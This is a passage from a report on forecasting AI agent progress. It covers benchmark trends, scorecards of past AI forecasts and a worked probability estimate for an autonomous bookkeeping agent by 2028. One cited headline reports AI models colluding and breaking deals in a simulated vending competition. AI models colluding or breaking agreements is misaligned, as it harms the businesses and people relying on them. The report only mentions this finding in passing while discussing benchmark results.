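| Task length at 80% success | 15 minutes, February 2025 | 3.1 hours, April 2026 |
| Customer service with tools | Under 50%, 2024 | 98.7% on a later version, December 2025 |
| Recall from about a million tokens | 18.5%, 2025 | 76%, February 2026 |
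| Same outcome on repeated runs | Low, 2024 | Low, mid-2026 |
| Price of a fixed ability | Start of any year | About a fiftieth a year later (median, to early 2025) |
| Memory across months | No comparable tests | No comparable tests |
| Share of own mistakes repaired | No comparable tests | No comparable tests |

Tool use was an obvious bottleneck in 2024, because an agent that failed half of its short customer-service tasks could not be trusted to work unsupervised, but it no longer is. The weakest measured abilities are now noticing errors that no tool reports and the closely related ability to judge what matters. Memory across months could be just as weak, but nobody has tested it for long enough to know.

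Results for newer models fit this pattern. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) also described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step up from Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. The poor results that Newsroom America reported on November's tests of judgment, and Hong on real office work, also fit this pattern.

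Agents' memory, tool use, error recovery and cost have therefore improved over the same period, but at very different rates. A shared cause would produce this pattern if it had a strong effect on whatever developers can score automatically and a weak effect on the rest. For example, developers can easily create a timeout during training and score how the agent responds, but it is much harder to deliberately produce a mistaken belief that nothing contradicts for 80 steps and reward the agent for catching it.

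### How far one enabler has made up for another

Hamilton's estimates suggest that agents now handle longer tasks but that the pattern of their failures hasn't changed. His estimate of k stayed near 0.6 as models improved, while λ rose, which means that newer models fail less often at every stage of a task. Their failure rate still falls more slowly over the course of a task than people's does.

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the early Mythos Preview, the 50% time horizon grew about 18-fold. On the constant-rate model, this means that unrepaired errors per hour of work fell about 18-fold, which could be because agents make fewer errors or because they repair more of them. If agents used to repair half of their errors and now repair 90%, better recovery accounts for a fivefold reduction, and they need to make only about 3.5 times fewer errors. If recovery hasn't changed, they must make about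 18 times fewer. Time horizons can't be used to tell these cases apart, because the score depends only on the product e × (1 − r), where e is the number of errors made per hour and r is the share repaired.

In a self-contained programming task, it hardly matters whether an agent avoids errors or fixes them later, because only the final program has to work. Recovery helps much less in bookkeeping, where some mistakes take effect immediately. A forecaster who extends the time-horizon trend to the bookkeeping agent is assuming that agents have become more accurate, not just better at correcting their mistakes.

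Cheap computing can partly make up for agents' weakness in noticing mistakes, since a company can pay for a second agent to check the first. Wang, Wen and colleagues thought that independent judges reading the unused evidence could have caught most of the errors they studied. Suppose the bookkeeping agent gets 1% of 1,000 monthly invoices wrong and corrects 80% of those errors before paying, which leaves two wrong payments a month. A second agent that catches half of those would reduce the number to one. But a copy of the first agent might accept the same forged letterhead and catch neither.

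## How recent AI forecasts made by each method have scored

AI has improved faster since early 2025 than most forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and not by much. Advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

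Many of these forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd is on the panel. Panelists can use any method, so their medians are direct judgments, though some panelists will have looked at a trend. Ajeya Cotra of METR made her forecast by extending a trend and published it in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

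| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Who made it, and how | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd, judgment based on two trends | 32% | 94% in September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Median LEAP expert, direct judgment | 14% | At least 33%, soon after the survey |
| Task length at 80% success | Median LEAP expert, direct judgment | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
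| Task length at 50% success | Cotra, trend raised slightly | 24 hours | About 40 hours in November |
| Yearly revenue rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together | LEAP superforecasters, direct judgment | $90 billion | $100 billion in July |

The programming forecast was several years too slow. The median expert didn't expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

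The panel's forecast of task length almost exactly matches an older METR trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the 80% time horizon as 1.5 hours on April 20, when the survey began. The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours by December 31 implies 1.2 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every seven months, the pace METR had reported a year earlier. At the faster pace METR had since measured for models released from 2023 onwards, the forecast would have been 5.8 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

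Cotra also relied too much on the older trend. The 50% horizon was just under five hours, and at the long-run pace it would have reached somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She forecast 24 hours, with a range from 15 to 40, because progress might have sped up. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was measured at about 12 hours, she had raised her end-of-year forecast to more than 100 hours (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). METR's November tests found a horizon of about a working week, which is at the top of her first range and less than half of her second forecast. She may have overreacted to one very uncertain measurement.

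The 80% horizon has usually been about a sixth of the 50% horizon. At that ratio, Cotra's 24 hours becomes about four hours at 80%, only slightly more than the panel's 3.4. November's 40 hours becomes a little under seven, close to the six hours Todd had forecast.

Todd attributed his too-slow forecasts to two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a low score can climb. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, although the first gain looks trivial. Both are mistakes in using a trend, but a forecaster who ignored trends could have made them too.

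### A famous mathematics problem, expected in 2054

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054, some 29 years away. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

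Other forecasters were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having a new insight. He was in effect treating new insight as another requirement, and it turned out to be much less of an obstacle than he expected.

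By extending the FrontierMath trend, forecasters could have seen that AI was getting closer to solving a famous open problem. They could not have predicted when it would happen, because nobody knew what score an AI would need first.

### Forecasts that were about right or too fast

Most forecasters expected AI to have little visible effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd judges that they were right. He had written that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while".

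The 421 people who took a survey about AI progress in 2025 also did fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results. Most of the respondents were junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
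| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, use of desktop software | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

A few dozen people explained how they reached their answers. Many whose Cybench forecasts were too low had argued that the test looked hard and had not extrapolated from its past scores. For revenue, many extrapolated by multiplying the starting figure by two or three, but the starting figure in the survey, $4.7 billion, was outdated. Tripling the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would have given about $19 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew almost fivefold.

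The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of three kinds of risk from its models. The median probabilities were 60%, 65% and 30%, and OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to mean much. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no better or worse than those who expected it later, so their disagreement about the 2030s must have come largely from something other than next year's test scores.

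The best-known premature forecasts were about whole jobs. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), the website AI Forecast Ledger counts four of five prominent predictions as wrong, including Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be bold. Still, a job resembles a capability with many requirements much more than a benchmark does.

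Older records don't show that forecasters consistently underestimated AI progress. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers had predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their overall view of progress "just right". An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that people in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions from 2022, which covered AI as well as climate, nuclear and pandemic risks.

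The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts for the year ahead. It counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong, which gives a score of 57% if partly right forecasts get half marks. As with the old military forecasts, that score means little unless we know how hard the questions were.

### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 graded its own scenario by pace, where 100% means that events are on schedule. For example, it predicted that OpenAI's valuation would reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. The valuation reached that level in October, six months after publication, so the pace was roughly a third.

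*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, averaged across categories of prediction. The mean of the individual predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, while SWE-bench Verified was far behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 compared with 85% in the scenario. Time horizons were on schedule compared with what the forecasting model should have shown, but a third too slow compared with the graph published in 2025, which contained an error.

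In August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. New data explains some of the rise, but the forecasters had also stopped counting their benchmark predictions for mid-2025, some of which had been among the slowest. Their predictions about public concern over AI had done worst. They also saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which it does by mid-2026 in the scenario. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario gave the largest AI company revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

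The scenario therefore somewhat overestimated the pace of progress during a period when nearly everyone else underestimated it. It drew on the gap model described earlier, but its predictions form one detailed story, so these grades don't measure how well anyone estimated the separate gaps.

Kokotajlo also uses the pace to forecast that a company will have an automated coder in mid-2027 if events continue at 75% of the scenario's speed, or in early 2028 if they continue at 60%. This is holistic judgment, since he doesn't ask what caused the delay. He assumes that later stages will be delayed in the same proportion as earlier ones, which would be wrong if a requirement that hasn't mattered so far becomes the main obstacle.

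Lifland's changing estimates show the risk of scoring forecasts before their dates. In April 2025 his gap model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he chose 2030 to allow for problems he couldn't name. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date. By November he expected an even harder milestone in 2027. The model's date now looks better than his adjusted one, but he could change his mind again before anyone knows which was closer.

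### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The wording of a question can change an answer by more than most of the errors above. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another group estimated the same for every occupation. The dates for a 50% chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

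*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to the time businesses need to adopt the technology, but the survey instructed both groups to "think feasibility, not adoption". If respondents followed that instruction, adoption time can't explain the later date.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but the order of the questions may have contributed. Before the occupations group gave a date for the automation of all occupations, its members gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This resembles listing requirements and dwelling on the hardest. Support theory would predict a later date, because each difficult job is another way full automation could be delayed. The survey can't confirm this explanation, since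 the two groups' questions differed in other ways. For example, only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The researchers also estimated how far their fields had progressed towards human-level performance since they started working in them. Grace and colleagues extrapolated those rates of progress to get a third estimate from the same survey.

| Question in the 2023 survey | Years until human level |
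|---|---|
| Progress in the researcher's own field, extended at the same rate | 19 |
| Every task, asked directly | 24 |
| Every occupation, after questions about particular jobs | 93 |

The first two figures are close, although the first is a median projection for single fields and the second is the time until there is a 50% chance of machines doing everything. Estimates also varied with the form of the answer: people who named the year in which the tasks milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

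In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines*, Adamczewski (2024) recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations. This keeps one wording from deciding the result, but it can't show which wording leads to better forecasts. A forecaster using her own judgment about the bookkeeping agent could ask herself both "when will an agent do all the bookkeeping?" and "when will no bookkeeping task need a person?" If her answers are ten years apart, she shouldn't trust either to within a year or two.

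### What the scores can't settle about method

These scorecards contain dozens of forecasts but much less independent evidence, because most cover the same 18 months and a single change in the pace of progress led many of them to underestimate it. If progress had returned to its older trend in 2025, the same people using the same methods would have forecast it accurately or overestimated it. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were in fact somewhat too high on benchmarks and too low on revenue.

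Direct judgment and trend extrapolation both predicted slower progress than occurred. Decomposition cannot yet be credited with doing better, because few forecasts of explicit conjunctions have reached their dates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast for 2043 still has sixteen years to run, although evidence now weighs against several of its inputs.

We can at least compare dates calculated from explicit models with dates from judgment. Grace and colleagues cite a review in which the models' median dates for human-level or transformative AI ranged from 2052 to after 3000, while most groups relying on judgment gave dates between 2039 and 2060. The most distant model dates now look implausible. But the models used many different methods, such as comparing AI with the brain's computing power, and most did not multiply the probabilities of a list of requirements.

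Scoring the conditional probabilities in a chain is even harder. If a forecaster gives low cost a 90% chance provided that good memory arrives by 2028, nobody can score that forecast unless good memory arrives by then. Language models could supply many more such forecasts for testing. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that these models now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

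Benchmark scores are also the wrong outcome for testing forecasts of capabilities that need several advances at once. FrontierMath problems have answers a computer can check, and an AI can do well on them without remembering last month's work or costing less than a clerk. Revenue reflects more of what customers need, but it can grow quickly while people still check everything agents do.

### A birthday party and a wedding

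Some of Cotra's other forecasts are more like a forecast about the bookkeeping agent. In January 2026 she named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. She judged each task as a whole. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports how these forecasts stood on August 13.

| Field | Task given 80% | August | Task given 20% | August |
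|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Play *Slay the Spire 2* like a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-standard short film | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game | Not done |
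| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Done in spirit |

Cotra thought AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. Logistics was only roughly on schedule. To organize the child's party, an agent has to find a date, invite about 20 guests, track replies, and order food and decorations within a budget and everyone's dietary limits. She thought "every component is there" but hadn't seen an agent do the whole thing. She also suggested that an agent might manage it if somebody spent more on setup and computing than the party is worth, in which case the remaining obstacle is price.

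She blamed the difficulty of the wedding task on agents' poor reliability and judgment. A list of tools, such as email, calendars and payments, would have included neither. This is the best evidence in these records that a capability can lag behind its parts, but it comes from one person's assessment of two tasks, made four and a half months before the year ended.

### AGI questions with several parts

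Metaculus has a long-running question on AGI that requires a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems. The median forecast moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. In 2024, leading models passed the 90% average required on the exam, but that is little evidence of when a robot will be able to build the car. Finishing an easy part can still move the median for the whole question earlier, if forecasters take it as evidence of faster overall progress.

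LEAP's question about AGI requires a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as they do. A majority of panelists must also agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens by then, a median date of 2050. That implies a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%), so the date for an even chance is later than 2050.

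The same experts expected agents to do eight-hour software tasks at 80% success by 2030, which left about 20 years for everything else the definition requires. The 2030 date already looks late, because if the 80% horizon is now a little under seven hours, it will reach eight in about a month at the recent pace. But a forecaster can't move the AGI date earlier by the same amount, because the panel did not say how it divided the 20 years among price, other occupations and persuading one another.

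Another LEAP question bundled many achievements into a scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030. Experts predicted what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the closest match to what had happened. Their answer was 23%, which *Introducing LEAP* at first presented as a probability. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario, the average answer would be 23% even though there was no chance of a majority choosing it. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) corrected its wording after readers objected. The scenario also needed only to be the closest match, so panelists could choose it even if several of its achievements hadn't happened.

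To compare forecasts of the separate conditions with a forecast of both together, LEAP would have to ask when AI will meet the AGI definition's performance standard at any price, how likely it is to be cheap enough by then, and when it will meet both conditions. Different panelists should answer the last question, so that nobody adjusts one answer to fit the others.

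## One forecast made three ways

A forecaster can compare the methods by applying each to the same question. In the bookkeeping example, the question is whether an AI agent will, by the end of 2028, keep a small company's books for three months without human correction, to an accountant's satisfaction, for under $500 a month. The test scores and prices below are real, but the probabilities and waiting times are illustrative, and another forecaster could reasonably choose others.

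### Deciding what counts as success

Nobody could score the question as worded. One lucky run at a company with twelve invoices a month might count as success, and accountants differ in what satisfies them. The forecaster therefore writes stricter terms:

- Fifty American companies with five to 20 employees take part in a published trial, and the agent must pass at 40 of them, or 80%.
- The agent records bills and sales, matches the books to the bank statements and closes each month. It doesn't prepare tax returns.
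- It may ask the owner up to ten questions a month, such as what a payment was for. Nobody may correct its entries, including the seller's staff.
- An accountant who had no part in the setup checks the books afterwards. A company fails if any month's profit is wrong by more than 1% of that month's sales.
- The $500 covers everything the company pays for the service.
- If nobody runs such a trial, the question is void.

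This question would be much harder if it involved tax returns. The best model passed only 10.8% of its attempts at the professional assignments in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*.

The three months must end by December 31, 2028, so the agent must be ready by October 1, about 22 months after November 2026.

The reliability threshold is stricter than it looks, because the agent has to get three months right in a row. If each month's result is independent of the others, an agent that gets 92% of months right will pass at 78% of companies and miss the 80% target, while one that gets 94% right will pass at 83% and meet it. If the target were 95% of companies, the agent could get only about a quarter as many months wrong.

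### Where agents stand in late 2026

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this work. Accounting experts wrote 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting bills, set at ten invented companies at the end of a month. In July the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria but met all of a task's criteria in only 9.5% of attempts. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right in all eight attempts.

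Tasks had 13.7 criteria on average. If Claude had met each one independently with a probability of 56.4%, it would have completed about 0.04% of tasks. It completed far more because the criteria it met were concentrated in some of the tasks.

None of the failures that Benchek and colleagues classified for the top three models involved tool use, and most were reasoning errors. In one, Claude treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. The tasks are harder than ordinary bookkeeping because the team kept the companies on which models had scored worst.

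By late November the top score had risen to 71.5%, achieved by Gemini 4 Argon, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Mercor, which built the test with the finance software company Ramp, had cut it to 100 tasks by then, so this score isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that the best models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

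Price is less of a problem. When Benchek and colleagues allowed up to $50 a task, Claude Fable 5 spent $32.36 on average and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 spent $5.25, and their scores were within four points of each other. Each company had a month's work of 16 tasks, which would cost about $518 with Claude and $84 with Muse Spark.

These tasks cover a single month, and mistakes do more damage when they carry over into later months. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes AccountingBench, in which models closed the books of a real business using a year of its records. In 2025 the best models' figures started close to a human accountant's, then moved further away as uncorrected errors built up.

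Business simulations also last a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes one in which an agent runs a vending machine business and deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. Andon Labs, which made the simulation, estimates that a strong human strategy would end the year with about $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that when three models ran competing machines this summer, the best averaged $11,182. Slides from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), show Claude Fable 5 finishing behind the older Claude Opus 4.7, so the forecaster has no steady trend in these simulations to extend.

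### First estimates of 9%, 89% and 19%

For the decomposition, the forecaster lists six requirements. She gives 50% to accurate monthly books, 70% to keeping track of things across three months, 60% to noticing its own mistakes, 75% to knowing when to ask the owner, 80% to the price and 70% to acceptance by auditors and regulators:

50% × 70% × 60% × 75% × 80% × 70% = 9%

For the trend, she uses METR's time horizon. Suppose a bookkeeper needs 20 hours a month for such a company, or 60 hours for the three months. If the 80% horizon is still a sixth of the 50% horizon, it is now about 6.7 hours, and it doubles every 3.6 months:

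3.6 × log₂(60 ÷ 6.7) = 11.4 months

That points to November 2027, almost a year before the agent has to be ready. She gives an 80% chance that the true wait will be between half and twice her estimate. If the wait follows a log-normal distribution, the agent has an 89% chance of being ready in time.

Her gap model starts from the same milestone and adds eight months for accounting judgment that no program can score, four for memory across months, four for knowing when to ask, three for price and five for gaps she can't name. These total 24 months, so the agent is ready in November 2029. With the same range of half to double, the chance that it is ready by October 2028 is 19%.

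### Tracing the disagreement

The 89% figure depends on a trend that doesn't suit accounting. METR's tasks are mostly programming, while many accounting decisions depend on judgment that is hard to score. The forecaster therefore switches to the accounting scores.

Between July and November, the odds of the best model meeting a criterion rose from 1.3 to 2.5. That is a doubling every 4.2 months. With 16 tasks and 13.7 criteria each, a company's month has about 219 criteria. Suppose one miss in ten is serious enough to spoil the month. For 80% of companies to pass, the agent can then miss only 0.34% of criteria, which means odds of about 292:

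4.2 × log₂(292 ÷ 2.5) = 29 months

| Companies that must pass | Months that must be right | Ready, on this trend | Illustrative chance of being ready in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.4% | September 2028 | 50% |
| 80% | 92.8% | April 2029 | 38% |
| 95% | 98.3% | January 2030 | 26% |

The chances in the table assume an 80% probability that the true wait is between a third and three times as long as the trend implies. The range is wide because the trend has only two points and the tasks changed between them. Other office work may have improved faster. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of banking, consulting and legal tasks, the best score in January was 24.0%, and by November Mercor listed 84.2%. If those scores are comparable, the odds doubled about every two and a half months, and at that pace the accounting agent would be ready in spring 2028. The calculation also treats misses as independent,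 but they cluster, so more months would be free of errors than calculated. However, the rarest problems may be the slowest to go away.

The accounting trend also leaves out three enablers. It doesn't cover memory from one month to the next, and the test's designers removed tasks in which an agent should ask for missing information. A better score doesn't make the agent cheap, either. The forecaster needs the probability that all three enablers will be in place if the monthly books are accurate, which her decomposition should give her.

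But two entries on that list are unnecessary. One is approval by auditors or regulators, which the terms don't require. The other is noticing mistakes. If the monthly books are accurate, the agent either makes few mistakes or already repairs them, so a separate entry counts the same problem twice. Removing both entries raises the product from 9% to 21%.

She estimated the remaining entries for an average future, so they are too low for one in which agents already keep accurate books. Such an agent could probably also keep useful notes. In *YC-Bench*, which simulates running a company, notes were the only way to preserve information that no longer fitted in the model's context, and how much a model used them was the best predictor of its success. This doesn't prove that notes caused the success, but it supports a higher estimate for memory. The July costs justify a higher estimate for price.

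| Requirement, given the ones above it | First estimate (illustrative) | Revised (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate monthly books | 50% | 50% |
| Memory across three months | 70% | 90% |
| Notices its own mistakes | 60% | removed |
| Knows when to ask the owner | 75% | 85% |
| Costs under $500 a month | 80% | 95% |
| Accepted by auditors and regulators | 70% | removed |
| **Product** | **9%** | **36%** |

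Given accurate books, the joint probability of memory, asking and price is now 73%. Multiplying the 38% from the trend by this 73% gives 28%.

The remaining difference between 36% and 28% comes entirely from accuracy, where her own estimate is 50% and the trend gives 38%. She has reason to be more optimistic, because the product doesn't have to rely on a model alone. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) planted errors in the accounts of invented Brazilian companies and measured how much money each system would lose through fines and false alarms. When the scanned documents were clean, a program with fixed rules lost R$108 on average and the best agent lost R$5,699. The rules did much worse on poor scans, but in a later, exploratory round the cheapest setup used a model to read the pages and the rules to do the checking.

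Those errors were artificial and of known types, which suit fixed rules. In Benchek and colleagues' tests, a harness built for accounting raised scores by only 1.2 points on average. The forecaster therefore keeps her estimate at 50% instead of raising it.

Her gap model has a similar fault. Her estimates for memory and for knowing when to ask assumed that developers would start from scratch, but they will work on both while they improve accounting judgment. She cuts both estimates to two months, removes the price gap and allows four months for gaps she can't name. The gaps now total 16 months instead of 24, and the agent is ready in March 2029. Its chance of being ready in time rises to 34%.

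### Combining the three answers

The simplest way to combine 36%, 28% and 34% is to average them, which gives 33%. Another is to convert each to odds, average the logarithms of the odds and convert back:

odds = (0.56 × 0.39 × 0.52)^(1/3) = 0.48, or 33%

The two methods agree because the estimates are close together and not extreme. Even with the first estimates of 9%, 89% and 19%, they give 39% and 36%. Both results include the errors she has since found, so correcting the estimates improves the forecast more than choosing a better average would.

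Averaging probabilities and averaging log odds can give noticeably different forecasts when the probabilities are small. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give 1% and 10%. The mean of the probabilities is 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2%. If one expert is right and nobody knows which, 5.5% is correct, because it weights each forecast by its chance of being right. Averaging log odds makes more sense if each expert has some evidence the other lacks, and it has done better in some comparisons on forecasting platforms.

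When the forecast is a date, averaging log odds can give different answers depending on how the dates are divided. Suppose one forecaster gives 5% to 2027, 45% to 2028 and 50% to later, and another gives 45%, 5% and 50%. Both think there is a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, so averaging their log odds on that question gives 50%. But taking the geometric mean for each of the three periods, and rescaling so that they add up to 100%, gives a 37.5% chance of arrival by then. Averaging the probabilities themselves gives 50% either way.

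The forecaster uses the ordinary average because her three methods share much of their evidence and she doesn't know which to trust. Their agreement only weakly supports 33%, since she revised each answer after seeing the others and used some of the same estimates in more than one method.

### Asking for conditional probabilities

She can also decide in advance what would change her mind. The Forecasting Research Institute developed an interview method for this, and *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of it with 24 people, most of them experts on risks from AI. The interviewer first asks how likely some distant outcome is, which in this test was human extinction caused by AI by 2100. They then ask for an earlier event that has at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that estimate, and how likely the outcome would be if that event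 happened. They can repeat this for a later year, assuming the earlier event has happened, to build a branching path towards the outcome.

The researchers turned the suggested events into 75 precise questions and had eight skilled forecasters rate some of them against popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average about nine times as informative as those from the platforms. This estimate is very rough because there were only eight raters and some of their answers were snap judgments.

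The bookkeeping forecaster should make two estimates of her probability, one assuming an event happens and one assuming it doesn't. Their average, weighted by the chance of each case, has to equal her overall forecast. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that some model will fully complete half of the accounting tasks by mid-2027, and she puts the agent's chance at 51% if that happens and 27% if it doesn't. Those numbers imply an overall forecast of 37%. If she still believes her original 33%, she can lower the 27% to 21%.

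Forecasting platforms collect such estimates with paired questions. In one, forecasters give the probability of an outcome if an earlier event happens, and in the other, the probability if it doesn't. Once the event happens or is ruled out, the platform scores the question whose condition came true and cancels the other. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has four such pairs based on the institute's study. Metaculus also lets forecasters give a range of dates for each branch (*Metaculus introduces conditional continuous questions*), which suits a gap model.

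The difference between two branches doesn't show what the event would cause. Companies that pay for a second agent to check the first might have worse books than others, because companies with complicated accounts are more likely to buy one. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* therefore recommends asking a separate, causal question when the person asking controls the condition.

Forecasters can also use conditional questions to try out somebody else's reasoning. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's list of events and filling in one's own probabilities. If the bookkeeping forecaster still gets 33% using an optimist's list, the two disagree about the probabilities. If she gets 60%, one of their lists probably has a missing or unnecessary entry.

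### What to watch for in 2027

An observation is worth waiting for if it could change the forecast a lot and has a reasonable chance of happening. Dai and colleagues measure both at once by the expected fall in uncertainty:

value = H(p) − q × H(p if yes) − (1 − q) × H(p if no)

Here p is the current forecast, q is the chance of a yes, and H measures uncertainty in bits, from zero for a certain outcome to one for an even chance. A successful early trial would raise the agent's probability to 78%, but it has only a 10% chance of happening. The mid-2027 accounting result would raise the probability only to 51% but is four times as likely, so learning the outcome of either would reduce uncertainty by about the same amount on average.

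Most of these values are higher than the 0.016 bits that the best model's sub-questions averaged in Dai and colleagues' test. Those sub-questions had to be answered within a month, but the forecaster may still be overestimating how much she would learn. She also shouldn't add the changes together. If a model completes half of the accounting tasks in June, she will already expect better consistency by December, so seeing it should change her forecast less than the table shows.

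| Observation (all probabilities illustrative) | Chance of yes | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no | Value in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By June, a model fully completes half of the APEX-Accounting tasks on the first try | 40% | 51% | 21% | 0.07 |
| By December, a model gets a quarter of those tasks right eight times out of eight | 30% | 54% | 24% | 0.06 |
| By December, an agent passes a three-month trial at half of the companies | 10% | 78% | 28% | 0.07 |
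| By December, a seller offers bookkeeping without human review for under $500 a month and pays for errors | 20% | 57% | 27% | 0.04 |
| By December, METR's 80% time horizon reaches 60 hours | 60% | 39% | 24% | 0.02 |
| By December, a model reaches $63,000 on Vending-Bench 2 | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.01 |
| In December, the most accurate accounting agent costs over $500 a month to run | 10% | 24% | 34% | 0.003 |
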